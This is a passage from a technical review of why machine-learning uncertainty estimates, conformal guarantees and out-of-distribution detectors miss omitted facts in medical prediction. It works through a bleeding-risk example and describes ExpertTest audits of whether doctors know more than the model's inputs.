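Uncertainty estimates can also be wrong when the inputs contain everything relevant. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that the standard methods systematically overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty. The main cause is bias, an error that all the models share. Bias often comes from regularisation, the constraints developers impose during training to keep a model from fitting noise.

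One demonstration used artificial data from a curve with two regions. The left region was hard to learn but had almost no noise, while the right was simple but noisy. Regularisation kept a deep ensemble from learning the left region. A network learns its predicted variance from the squared gaps between outcomes and predictions, so the ensemble predicted noise there when there was almost none. Its networks also agreed with one another in that region, so the epistemic estimate was low where the predictions were worst.

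In a second test, they trained 10 networks on each of 20 newly generated data sets. The spread of predictions across all 200 networks shows how much the predictions depend on the random starting weights and the particular data. An ordinary ensemble of 10 networks underestimated this spread because its members all learn from one data set. The other methods they tested also underestimated it, including ensembles whose members learn from resampled versions of the data.

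The demonstration uses a single input. A real data set gave similar results, but the demonstration shows the direction of the errors rather than their likely size in a medical model. It also shows why a high aleatoric estimate is hard to interpret. If regularisation made a network give no weight to a recorded medication list, the network would report the same 14% and 0.1204 as if the list did not exist. Developers can detect this by comparing predictions with outcomes among patients who take blood thinners, but only if the data include the list. Jiménez and colleagues advise developers to check for bias separately, using held-out data or expert knowledge, and to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds.

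### Guarantees that hold on average

Better calibration would not help the bleeding patients, because the 14% estimate is already well calibrated. Heiss and colleagues' method, JUCAL, rescales the predicted spread and the disagreement between models separately. In text classification tests, this reduced a standard measure of prediction error by up to 15% compared with existing methods. However, no rescaling can distinguish between patients with identical records.

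Conformal prediction offers a stronger guarantee by turning a model's output into a set of outcomes, or a range of values, that contains the true outcome at a chosen rate. The method measures the model's errors on held-out cases and makes the sets just large enough to cover the chosen share of those cases. The guarantee holds for any model, as long as new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones.

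This guarantee is also an average. Suppose every patient belongs to the original bleeding group and the hospital chooses a rate of 85%. The method gives everyone the set "no intervention needed", which is correct for 86% of patients overall and 95% of those who do not take blood thinners, but only 50% of those who do. If the hospital chooses 90% instead, every patient gets a set that contains both outcomes, which is always correct but useless. More generally, a 90% guarantee can hold even if the sets are wrong for every member of a group that makes up 10% of patients.

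Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, looked for such gaps in forecasts of Alzheimer's biomarkers and cognitive scores up to four years ahead, using cohorts of 400 and 658 people. They tested two standard methods, one that uses the same error margin for everyone and one that calibrates each subgroup separately. In 57 of 68 combinations of subgroup, forecasting model and target rate, at least one method's ranges contained the high-risk subgroup's true values less often than the target rate. With the single margin, overall coverage met the target, but coverage of subgroups at high clinical risk was 6.1 percentage points too low on average. For the most severely impaired patients in the smaller cohort, the 90% ranges contained the true values at 82.5% of visits, although there were only 40 such visits.

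Zhong and colleagues identify two causes. A subgroup in which large errors are more common needs wider ranges than the population does, and more data will not fix this as long as everyone gets the same margin. Calibrating each subgroup separately fixes it in principle, but a 95% guarantee requires at least 19 patients per subgroup. Their method, which pools data for small subgroups, raised coverage of the severely impaired patients from 82.5% to 90% by roughly doubling the width of the ranges. The method requires a record of each patient's subgroup.

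Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) try to do without such labels in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*. Their method learns from the inputs which patients' predictions tend to have similar errors, and it narrowed the coverage gaps between subgroups in their experiments. This can help with a hidden subgroup only if its records differ from those of other patients. Even a method that achieved its target coverage rate for every possible record, which is impossible without further assumptions, would achieve it only on average across patients who share a record but differ in the omitted fact.

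### What the estimates do well

Uncertainty estimates can identify groups of patients whose outcomes are mixed, and some recent methods do this much better than a standard ensemble. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict five outcomes from hospital notes, including death within seven days of discharge. They then trained a set of small classifiers on the models' representations with two extra penalties. The first penalises confident wrong predictions and uncertain correct ones. The second pulls each patient's predicted risk towards the share of similar patients who had the outcome, most strongly when those patients' outcomes were mixed.

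For seven-day mortality, the probability that the higher-risk patient in a random pair receives the higher score rose from 0.85 to 0.89 with CURA. CURA also cut the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, from 0.032 to 0.015. A deep ensemble lowered it only to 0.029, and Monte Carlo dropout made it slightly worse. In four of the five tasks, CURA gave confident low-risk predictions to the smallest share of patients who went on to have the outcome.

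The predicted risks are still too inaccurate to treat as actual probabilities. Only 0.88% of patients died within seven days, so predicting 0.88% for everyone would give a Brier score of about 0.009, which is better than CURA's. This is probably because the training gives extra weight to the rare outcome, which inflates the risks. CURA's strength is ranking patients. When the model automatically handled the patients with the least uncertain predictions and doctors handled the rest, CURA missed fewer deaths than the other methods at most workloads.

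CURA's uncertainty score depends only on the predicted risk. It is 0 when the risk is 0% or 100%, and 1 when the risk is 50%. For risks below 50%, ranking patients by uncertainty is therefore the same as ranking them by risk, and the score contains no separate information about missing facts. The bleeding patients with a predicted risk of 14% would all score 0.58. That score might still lead a doctor to review the group and ask about blood thinners. If only 5% took blood thinners, the score would be 0.38, and the doctor would be less likely to do so.

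### Mapping where a missing fact matters

If a fact is available during training, developers can do better by training models with and without it, as Guo and colleagues do, and comparing the two predictions for each patient. The squared difference between the predictions, averaged over patients with similar records, estimates the second term in Gruber and colleagues' formula, which is 0.0324 for blood thinners. Another model can learn to predict this average from X alone. When the system is in use, that model's predictions can indicate which patients to ask about the fact.

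*Characterizing the Predictive Impact of Modalities with Supervised Latent-Variable Modeling* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2026) combines these steps in one model, PRIMO, which learns from complete and incomplete cases together. When data are missing, PRIMO draws many plausible versions of what the missing data might have contributed, makes a prediction from each, and measures how far the predictions lie from their average. In the bleeding example, a perfectly trained version would score blood thinners at 0.144 and family history at 0.032.

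They tested PRIMO on intensive-care records. The basic data were the patient's age, type of admission and chronic conditions. Twelve measurements taken hourly over the first day, such as heart rate and temperature, could be missing. They also trained ordinary models with and without these measurements.

| Prediction | Accuracy without the measurements | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour diagnosis | 91.4% | 91.4% |
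| Respiratory diagnosis | 56.2% | 68.2% |
| Time until death, in six ranges | 76.4% | 77.9% |

PRIMO's scores showed the same pattern, low for tumours and high for respiratory disease. They were most informative for time until death, where the measurements added little accuracy overall. Most patients' predictions hardly depended on the missing data, but some depended on it strongly, mainly those closer to the high-risk outcomes. A developer who looked only at the overall gain of 1.5 points might have decided not to collect the measurements for anyone.

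No one has yet verified the scores for individual patients, because there is no record of how much a missing measurement would have mattered to each one. In an artificial test where the hidden value affected the answer only when the visible value was negative, the scores were correctly higher for those cases. To find out whether the decision would change, the hospital would also need to count how many of the plausible predictions fall on the other side of its treatment threshold.

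A more serious problem is that Madaan and colleagues hid the measurements at random. Doctors order many tests because they suspect a particular condition, so patients who had a test differ from those who did not. A map learned from the first group may be wrong for the second.

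## What out-of-distribution detection catches and misses

A model's uncertainty estimates are less reliable for patients unlike those in its training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors score how much each input differs from that data. When the score passes a cut-off, the system can withhold its prediction or send the case to a person. This can catch a broken input, but it usually misses a record that omits an important fact, because the record still resembles the training data.

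### How the main detectors work

The simplest detector needs only the model's predicted probabilities. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) treats a low probability for the most likely class as a sign of an unfamiliar input. For a bleeding patient with a predicted risk of 14%, this probability is 0.86. At a risk of 50% it is 0.50, the lowest possible value with two classes. The detector would therefore flag patients near 50% even if the model had seen many like them in training.

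Energy scores use the logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. In its simplest form, the energy is:

energy = −log(e^f₁ + e^f₂ + …)

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the logits. Logits of 10 and 8 give the same probabilities as logits of 3 and 1, namely 88% and 12%, but the energies are −10.1 and −3.1. Training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs, so the detector flags high values. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, compared the two scores on a standard image benchmark, with cut-offs that accepted 95% of familiar images. The maximum probability let through 51% of unfamiliar images and the energy score 33%.

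Distance-based detectors use the representation instead. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) finds the average representation μ of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The score for a case with representation r is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

(r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

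With a single feature, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared number of standard deviations from the average, so a case three standard deviations away scores 9. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) instead uses the distance to the k-th closest training case, which avoids assumptions about the shape of each class.

Density models learn from the inputs alone which combinations of values are common, and flag rare ones. Some estimate a probability density directly. Others compress and reconstruct each input, and flag it as unfamiliar if the reconstruction is poor.

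Developers usually set the cut-off for all of these scores so that it accepts about 95% of held-out familiar cases. This fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5% but does not determine how many unfamiliar cases get through. Combining detectors also adds false alarms. The chest X-ray system in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* flags an image if any of four scores falls in the most extreme 5% for familiar images. That rule flags between 5% and 20% of familiar images, depending on how much the scores overlap.

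### Unfamiliar inputs that look familiar

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that detectors built on a classifier check whether the classifier's features are atypical or its predictions are unconfident. Neither is the same as checking whether the input comes from a different distribution.

In one experiment, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its representations of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because training had not required it to separate them. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar case as more unusual than a random familiar one.

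Confidence was no better at identifying unfamiliar inputs. Across 14 image models and three sets of unfamiliar images, a maximum-probability cut-off that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, four confidence-based scores each accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from image captions, a type of text missing from its training. Familiar photographs could also be mistaken for unfamiliar ones. Models had low confidence in any one label when a familiar photograph contained several objects, and the detectors could barely tell these photographs from unfamiliar ones.

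Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies.

| Proposed fix | Result |
|---|---|
| Combine distance and confidence | Better on some image sets, with no consistent gain |
| Train the model to be unsure about a set of outliers | Better detection on most sets, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10% |
| Measure epistemic uncertainty | Detection got worse as the training data grew, because the uncertainty shrank |
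| Add an "other" class | With cups and skyscrapers as "other", the model recognised bottles and cans but missed hamsters and mice |
| Use larger models and more data | Steady improvement, but the largest model's features still left an error of over 5% on the hardest image set |
| Model the density of the inputs | Better models of the familiar data were sometimes worse detectors |

Density models can rate familiar inputs as unusual. If the training data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, a model that learns how common each breed is may rate any dog as 100 times more unusual than any cat. Rarity in the training data does not show that an input came from another source, because that also depends on how common such inputs are in the other source.

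These results are strong evidence against relying on the scores to find new kinds of object, but most of the experiments use photographs. Hospitals mainly care whether the prediction is wrong, and a scan from a new machine may be easy to read even if it comes from a different distribution.

### When the representation loses the difference

The dogs and cats example shows how a representation can lose a distinction present in the input. Training favours features that help with the network's task, so two different inputs can end up with nearly the same representation if the difference between them doesn't help. Any score computed from the representation is then nearly the same for both.

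*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) reports a likely medical example in a network trained to recognise surgical instruments in video. Detectors had difficulty separating clear frames from moderately smoky ones. The smoke was often in parts of the image without instruments, so the network probably encoded little of it. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that a network trained to recognise organs would have encoded more of the smoke.

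A developer can check for such a loss if the variable is known for some past cases. Suppose pharmacy records show which past patients with bleeding took blood thinners. The developer trains one small predictor of blood-thinner use on the raw record and another on the representation, then compares them on new patients. If the predictor using the raw record reaches an AUROC of 0.90 and the other reaches 0.60, the representation has lost much of the information. If both are near 0.50, the record probably didn't contain it. If both do well, the representation still contains the information, although the model may not be using it.

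The comparison can mislead when the raw input is hard to use. A small predictor may fail on an image's pixels but do well on a representation that has already organised them. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measures what a representation adds to a simpler baseline by giving a predictor both. Cao's test instead measures what the raw input adds to the representation. Because it predicts the outcome rather than a chosen variable, it also shows whether the lost information matters.

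### Results on medical images

Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detectors on microscope images, surgical video and brain scans. For moderately unfamiliar images, the average AUROC was 0.53 for maximum probability, 0.49 for energy, 0.72 for nearest neighbours and 0.79 for Mahalanobis distance. Confidence was sometimes higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. When the surgical network identified an instrument as a grasper, its average confidence was 79% on familiar video and 94% on video of robotic instruments it had never seen.

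A version of the Mahalanobis detector that used every layer of the network averaged 0.96, but its developers had tuned it on examples of unfamiliar images. It also relied heavily on visual differences such as scanner type, and did much worse on tissue that came from the same scanner and hospital but contained a different type of cell.

In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors could find actual errors by a model already in use for outlining the liver on CT scans. Three readers rated the model's outlines, and an outline counted as a failure if it needed major editing or was unusable. Two of the methods in the table compare the outputs of five networks trained on different parts of the data. One of them, surface agreement, measures how much of each pair of outlines lies within 2 millimetres of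 each other.

| Method | Failures caught, internal scans | Failures caught, external scans | Good outlines flagged, internal | Good outlines flagged, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 7 of 13 | 2 of 5 | 20% | 48% |
| Energy | 4 of 13 | 0 of 5 | 15% | 40% |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 10 of 13 | 5 of 5 | 37% | 46% |
| Surface agreement | 13 of 13 | 5 of 5 | 12% | 23% |

Surface agreement would be useful because a hospital could catch all 13 internal failures by reviewing about 59 of the 400 scans. But there were only 18 failures in total. The cut-offs also came from another 400 scans on which a radiologist had already identified 52 failures, and a hospital would need to repeat that work after a model update.

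Unfamiliar sources did not make the model worse. Readers rated its outlines almost the same on external scans, which came from 69 sites in seven countries, as on internal scans (4.49 and 4.47 out of 5). The failures mostly involved enlarged liver lobes, cysts, tumours and distended stomachs, which all appear on the scan, unlike an omitted fact.

### Faulty sensors and blank fields

Detectors are most useful when something has visibly gone wrong with the input. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, simulated this in intensive-care records by multiplying one value by 10, 100 or 1,000, as a faulty sensor or wrong unit might. They repeated the test with 100 different features. The table gives the average AUROC on one of their two databases.

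| Detector | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local density compared with that of nearby cases | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Mahalanobis distance, in a residual network | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Maximum probability, in a simple network | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

The maximum-probability detector did worse than guessing because the simple network's confidence rose as the values became more absurd. A hospital that relied on confidence would be most likely to trust the worst readings.

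Subtler differences were much harder to detect. The best detectors recognised patients from a different intensive-care database almost perfectly, but when the familiar group was patients over 70, no detector's AUROC for recognising younger patients exceeded 0.57. Newer methods have not solved the general problem. *CCD* (2026) had the highest average AUROC of 17 detectors across 14 data tables, at 0.82.

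Azizmalayeri and colleagues excluded patients with blank values, so their results do not show how well detectors handle missing fields. Whether a detector notices a blank depends on how the software fills it. If the software enters a zero for blood pressure, the record will look very unusual and a detector should catch it. If it enters the average, as the QRISK calculator does, that field adds little or nothing to the record's distance from the average patient, and the incomplete record may look more typical than a complete one. Counting blank fields before the software fills them in would be more reliable.

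An alarm also does not show that the strange value matters. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* points out that standard detectors for tabular data do not distinguish variables that affect the prediction from those that do not.

### When an omitted fact becomes more common

Suppose developers train the bleeding model at a hospital where 5% of patients with a given record take blood thinners. The model learns a risk of 7.25%, and the hospital sends these patients home. A second hospital then adopts the model. Its patients have the same records, but more of them take blood thinners.

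| Share taking blood thinners at the second hospital | Model's estimate | True average risk | Best action without knowing who takes them | Extra loss per patient from following the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.25% | 7.25% | Discharge | 0 |
| 10% | 7.25% | 9.5% | Discharge | 0 |
| 20% | 7.25% | 14% | Admit | 0.40 |
| 40% | 7.25% | 23% | Admit | 1.30 |

No OOD detector can tell these hospitals apart, because their inputs have the same distribution. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) states the general rule that if the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of any statistic computed from them, however much the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes.

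*Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease from features such as obesity. Developers train it on the general population and use it at a rehabilitation centre for recent smokers. The same level of obesity carries a different risk there, even though the risk given both obesity and smoking history is unchanged. *Prognostic Adjustment with Efficient Estimators to Unbiasedly Leverage Historical Data* (2023) makes the same point about clinical trials, where even a perfectly learned model of past patients will generally be wrong if an unobserved variable has a different distribution in the trial.

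A hospital with more patients on blood thinners may also have older patients or more recorded heart-rhythm disorders. A detector might flag these differences, but it would not show that the risk for a given record had changed.

### How long outcomes take to reveal the change

Outcomes can show that the risk has changed. If the second hospital follows its patients, it will find that about 14% need intervention, not 7.25%. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) proposes a cumulative chart that detects such gaps and shows roughly when the model lost calibration.

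Detection takes time because chance can produce similar gaps. For a single test with a 5% false-alarm rate to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 7.25% to 14% in the share of patients with this record who need urgent intervention, it must include about 200 such patients. If the hospital sees five a week, that takes 40 weeks, during which it sends home about 28 people who need urgent intervention. Detecting a rise to 9.5% would take about 1,500 patients, or nearly six years, although that rise would not change the best action.

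Retesting after every patient would produce more false alarms, and methods that control for this can be slow. The monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) detected a gradually expanding shift in 96% of runs, but with an average delay of 1,919 observations. In a simulation in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), a test detected overly extreme predictions in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients. That test accumulates evidence from the day of deployment, so the paper recommends restarting it every month or quarter to track changes. At five patients a week, however, a quarter includes only 65 patients with this record. Pooling them with other patients gives a larger sample but can hide a change that affects only one group.

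Some outcomes also take years to appear. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) found that a cardiovascular model increasingly overestimated risk for patients assessed later, which fits the long decline in cardiovascular disease in UK primary care. The error was modest, but directly confirming a similar error in a ten-year risk score could take a decade.

Other outcomes never reach the data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studied intensive-care outcomes that are known only if a clinician orders the relevant lab test. In the bleeding example, a patient who goes home and then needs treatment at another hospital may appear in the first hospital's data as a correct discharge. The observed rate would then be too low, and the shift would take longer to detect.

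### When the fact was never there

In the original example, 20% of patients with this record have always taken blood thinners, and the model's 14% estimate is already well calibrated. Every detector classifies the inputs as normal, and the calibration monitor shows no gap between predicted and observed rates.

A hospital can correct a shift and still lack information that would improve its decisions. When the second hospital finds that the risk is 14%, it can recalibrate the model and start admitting these patients. Predictions then match outcomes, so the monitor raises no further alarm, but finding out which patients take blood thinners would still be worth 0.40 per patient.

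## Testing whether experts know something the inputs do not contain

A doctor who asks a bleeding patient about blood thinners may use the answer to decide whether to admit the patient but not enter it in the record, so the model never receives it. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, call such knowledge side information. A hospital can test for it using only past inputs, decisions and outcomes, without knowing what the doctor learned.

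### Why comparing accuracy gives the wrong answer

The obvious check is whether doctors predict outcomes more accurately than the model. In the bleeding example, a rule that sends home every patient with the same record is right for 86% of them. A doctor who admits exactly the patients on blood thinners is also right for 86%, because half of those patients turn out not to need intervention:

0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.86

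If the doctor also admits one in ten of the other patients for no good reason, accuracy falls to 79%. The doctor is now less accurate than the rule but still knows who takes blood thinners, and that knowledge could save the hospital 0.40 per patient.

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur and colleagues simulate a similar case. The outcome is the sum of a recorded quantity, an unrecorded one and noise. The algorithm makes the best possible use of the recorded quantity. The expert sees both quantities but notices only whether each is positive or negative, and judges inconsistently. The expert's average squared error is 2.67, twice the algorithm's 1.33. Yet their test, ExpertTest, detected the expert's extra information in 94% of simulated data sets. When they gave the test both quantities, so that nothing was hidden, it raised a false alarm in 3% of data sets.

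People and models can also differ in which information they use. In an experiment on detecting deepfake videos, Guo and colleagues found that an AI system's predictions contained about 65% of the available decision-relevant information, while people's judgments contained about 15%. However, the two appeared to rely on different cues.

### How ExpertTest works

The null hypothesis is that the outcome Y and the expert's decision D are independent given the inputs:

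Y ⊥ D | X

If the hypothesis holds for the bleeding patients with identical records, those the doctor admits and those the doctor sends home have the same 14% risk. If the doctor instead admits only the patients on blood thinners, the risk is 50% for those admitted and 5% for those sent home. Rejecting the hypothesis means that the decisions contain information about the outcome that no algorithm trained on X alone can reproduce.

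The test has five steps:

1. Pair the cases whose inputs are most alike, using each case at most once.
2. Count the expert's errors in these pairs, or calculate some other loss.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, exchange the two decisions and leave the outcomes where they are.
4. Recalculate the loss.
5. Repeat the coin tosses many times, such as 1,000, and find how often the shuffled decisions have a lower loss than the real ones. Ties count as lower half the time.

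The share from the last step is approximately the p-value. If two patients have identical inputs and the expert knows nothing else that matters, each decision was equally likely to go to either patient. The real decisions should then do no better than the shuffled ones. The method doesn't require a model of how doctors decide.

With yes-or-no decisions and outcomes, a swap changes the number of errors only if the two patients had different decisions and different outcomes.

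| Pair | One patient | The other patient | Errors before swap | Errors after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Admitted, needed intervention | Sent home, did not need it | 0 | 2 |
| B | Admitted, did not need it | Sent home, needed intervention | 2 | 0 |
| C | Admitted, needed intervention | Admitted, did not need it | 1 | 1 |
| D | Admitted, did not need it | Sent home, did not need it | 1 | 1 |

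Suppose a hospital has 100 pairs, of which five are like A, one is like B, and swapping has no effect on the rest. Tossing a coin for each of the six pairs that matter gives 2⁶ = 64 equally likely results. In one of them, all six pairs are correct, which beats the doctors. In six of them, exactly one pair is wrong, which ties with the doctors. Counting half the ties, the probability of doing this well by chance is (1 + 3) / 64, or about 6.3%, so this is weak evidence that the doctors know something the inputs do not contain.

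### The emergency-department study

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. The inputs were the nine items used to calculate the Glasgow-Blatchford score, including the patient's sex. An adverse outcome meant an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or readmission within 30 days of being sent home. The researchers treated admission as a prediction that one of these would happen.

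By that standard, the doctors were right for 55% of patients, while admitting everyone with a score above 2 would have been right for 66%. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had an adverse outcome. By admitting so many, they missed only about 1% of the patients who had an adverse outcome, compared with the 3% that the score rule would have missed.

ExpertTest nevertheless found strong evidence that the doctors knew something the nine inputs did not contain.

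| Pairs | Pairs with identical inputs | Swaps that add errors | Swaps that remove errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 1,543 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

The counts for 100 pairs match the example worked by hand. With 500 pairs, the same calculation gives a probability of about 2 in 100,000. The result is the same however the two kinds of error are weighted, because every swap that changes the number of errors adds or removes one of each kind.

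The result for 500 pairs depends on only 23 of them, or 46 of the 1,000 patients. The doctors admitted most patients, so most pairs contain two admissions and provide no evidence either way. The 23 pairs are strong evidence that the doctors sometimes had extra information, but they don't show how often.

The results also don't show what information the doctors used. The researchers give blood thinners as an example of what a doctor might ask about, but the test cannot confirm that the doctors did so. The score groups laboratory values into bands, so two patients with the same inputs could have different haemoglobin levels, which their doctors would have seen. When Alur and colleagues matched patients on the exact values, 23 swaps added errors and 3 removed them among the closest 500 pairs, so the banding probably does not explain the result. However, the doctors may have used other parts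 of the record, such as age or a medication list, which a model with access to the whole record might also have been able to use.

### When close matches are rare

The test can give false positives if the paired patients are not alike. Suppose one patient in each pair has slightly lower blood pressure. That patient is more likely to be admitted and more likely to need intervention, so swapping the decisions adds errors even if the doctor used only the recorded blood pressure. In a simulation with three inputs and no hidden information, the test gave a false positive in every run when it paired all 500 cases.

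Inexact matches are harder to avoid when there are more inputs. If each input is a continuous measurement, the distance between matched cases shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of cases and d is the number of inputs. With nine such inputs, halving the distance takes about 512 (2⁹) times as many patients. The hospital study had so many exact matches only because the score uses bands and yes-or-no items.

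Using only the best matches reduces false alarms but makes real expertise easier to miss. In another simulation, a test with 25 pairs had an 80% chance of detecting expertise only if the expert ordered the two decisions in a pair correctly about 75% of the time. With 150 pairs, 60% was enough. Every pair in that simulation had different decisions and different outcomes. Fewer than 5% of pairs in the hospital study did, so a hospital would need far more patients. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that doctors have nothing to add.

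### Grouping cases that models cannot separate

A hospital also needs to know for which patients a doctor's judgment helps. Testing each of the 669 groups of identical patients separately is impractical, because most are tiny. Alur and colleagues instead group cases that are algorithmically indistinguishable, meaning that no model in a chosen class can usefully separate them. Formally, for every model f in the class, the covariance between its prediction and the outcome within the group must be close to zero:

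|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

If the class contains only a few models, the groups can simply be the cases to which every model gives the same answers. For a larger class, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, an algorithm keeps improving a predictor until no tree can improve it much further, and then groups cases by predicted risk. Within each group, a simple regression predicts the outcome from the expert's judgment. Its average squared error satisfies:

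error using the expert + 4 × Cov(Y, D)² ≤ error of any model in the class + 2α

In the bleeding example, the patients have identical records, so α is 0. If the doctor admits exactly those on blood thinners, the covariance is 0.20 × 0.50 − 0.14 × 0.20 = 0.072. The formula guarantees that using the doctor's decisions reduces the error by at least 4 × 0.072², or 0.021. The actual reduction is 0.0324, the part of the variance that the omission causes.

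Alur and colleagues tested the approach on 500 chest X-rays, comparing three radiologists with eight leading algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms reported a collapse for 148 patients (29.6%), and in this group the radiologists' answers were more informative. One radiologist correctly cleared 43% of the patients in the group who did not have a collapsed lung, but missed 16% of those who did.

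The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they extracted something from the input that the algorithms had missed. This finding is therefore not evidence that the input omitted a fact. The correct answers also came from the majority vote of five other radiologists, so habits that radiologists share could count as knowledge.

A second experiment comes closer to testing whether people use information that the model lacks. People looked at photographs of groups who had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The models received only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The best predictor built from shallow decision trees was right for 72.2% of photographs, and the most accurate set of participants was right for 67.3%. The participants' guesses still helped predict success among photographs that the trees could not distinguish.

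For the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues used shallow decision trees to reduce the 669 groups to seven. The doctors' decisions still carried information within these groups, particularly in one of them. But adding the decisions to the predictions lowered the average squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362 on 724 new patients, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving the decision to doctors in that one group and automating the rest would have reduced unnecessary admissions but caught only 97.4% of adverse outcomes, below the 99% that guidelines expect. The researchers compared 2,187 such policies on the same 724 patients, so the policies that looked best would probably do less well on other patients.

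### When the decision changes the outcome

ExpertTest assumes that the expert's decision does not affect the outcome, but admission can affect both what happens to a patient and what the hospital records. An admitted patient may have an urgent procedure for bleeding that would have stopped at home, and this counts as an adverse outcome. A patient who is sent home and readmitted to a different hospital system is recorded as having no adverse outcome. Both errors make the doctors look better informed than they were.

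The hospital study is partly protected against this because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed a procedure, and because readmissions within the same system counted as adverse outcomes. Of the 21 pairs in which the doctors were right, 14 would have to result from such errors and be dropped before the p-value rose above 5%. Admission may also prevent deaths, which would make the doctors' expertise harder to detect.

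The problem is worse when the decision is meant to change the outcome. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied advisers at Georgia State University who worked alongside an algorithm that flagged at-risk students. They prove that data on inputs, actions and outcomes cannot establish whether advisers used hidden information to target their help effectively. If students who received some advice did better, the advice might help everyone equally, or the advisers might have given it to students who would have done well anyway, and the data can be exactly the same in both cases.

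ExpertTest can still identify actions worth investigating. Schechtman and colleagues applied it to 20 kinds of action in records of 424 students and 3,507 meetings. They looked for actions associated with worse outcomes as well as better ones, because good advisers may concentrate on students in trouble. Five kinds of action were significantly associated with grades or with enrolment in the next term. For example, helping a student develop a degree plan was associated with high grades, and telling a student to make an appointment with lower ones.

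These five kinds made up 67% of all actions, but the advisers did not necessarily use hidden information to target all of them. One of the five, recommending a schedule, was routine for most students. The inputs also covered only the current semester and what the university knew at enrolment. An adviser who reacted to last term's grades would therefore appear to have hidden information, even though the university had those grades on file.

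The advisers' written notes help show what they knew. One adviser had arranged classes close together for a student whose health condition made walking difficult. Others mentioned students who had no permanent home or could not get their books. Requests for help with next term's schedule were a misleading clue, because the students who made them probably already planned to return.

Some of this information would be easy to add to a model. Low engagement, such as missing an earlier appointment, was by far the most common reason for telling a student to make an appointment. But many of the other reasons came up only a few times each, so a short list of new fields would not capture them all.

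### Information that would not change the decision

An expert's extra information may also have no practical value. The family history that separates risks of 22% and 12% has none, because the hospital should admit both groups. If a doctor knows the family history and sends the lower-risk patients home, ExpertTest would detect the extra information, given enough patients. But following the doctor would raise the expected loss per patient from 0.86 to 1.02.

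Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) make this objection to audits such as ExpertTest in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*. They propose measuring boundary regret, the loss from keeping the model's preferred action after hearing from the expert. This loss is zero whenever that action is still the best one given the expert's opinion. Its average over everything the expert might say equals the value of information.

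One study used chest X-rays to compare a model with five radiologists on five conditions, and looked at the tenth of cases in which radiologist and model disagreed most. When the threshold for acting was a probability of 50%, the radiologist's opinion had no estimated decision value in 11% of these cases. The radiologists' knowledge was the same at a threshold of 83%, but the figure rose to 97%. That higher threshold suits a setting where a false alarm is five times as bad as a missed case.

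This matters when radiologists can review only some of the X-rays. With the 50% threshold and time to review one case in ten, choosing cases by expected boundary regret improved the average reward by 0.088. Choosing those where the radiologist was expected to add the most information improved it by 0.046. Choosing cases close to the threshold improved it by 0.074 and didn't require an estimate of what the radiologist would say. With the 83% threshold, no method improved the reward by more than about 0.003.

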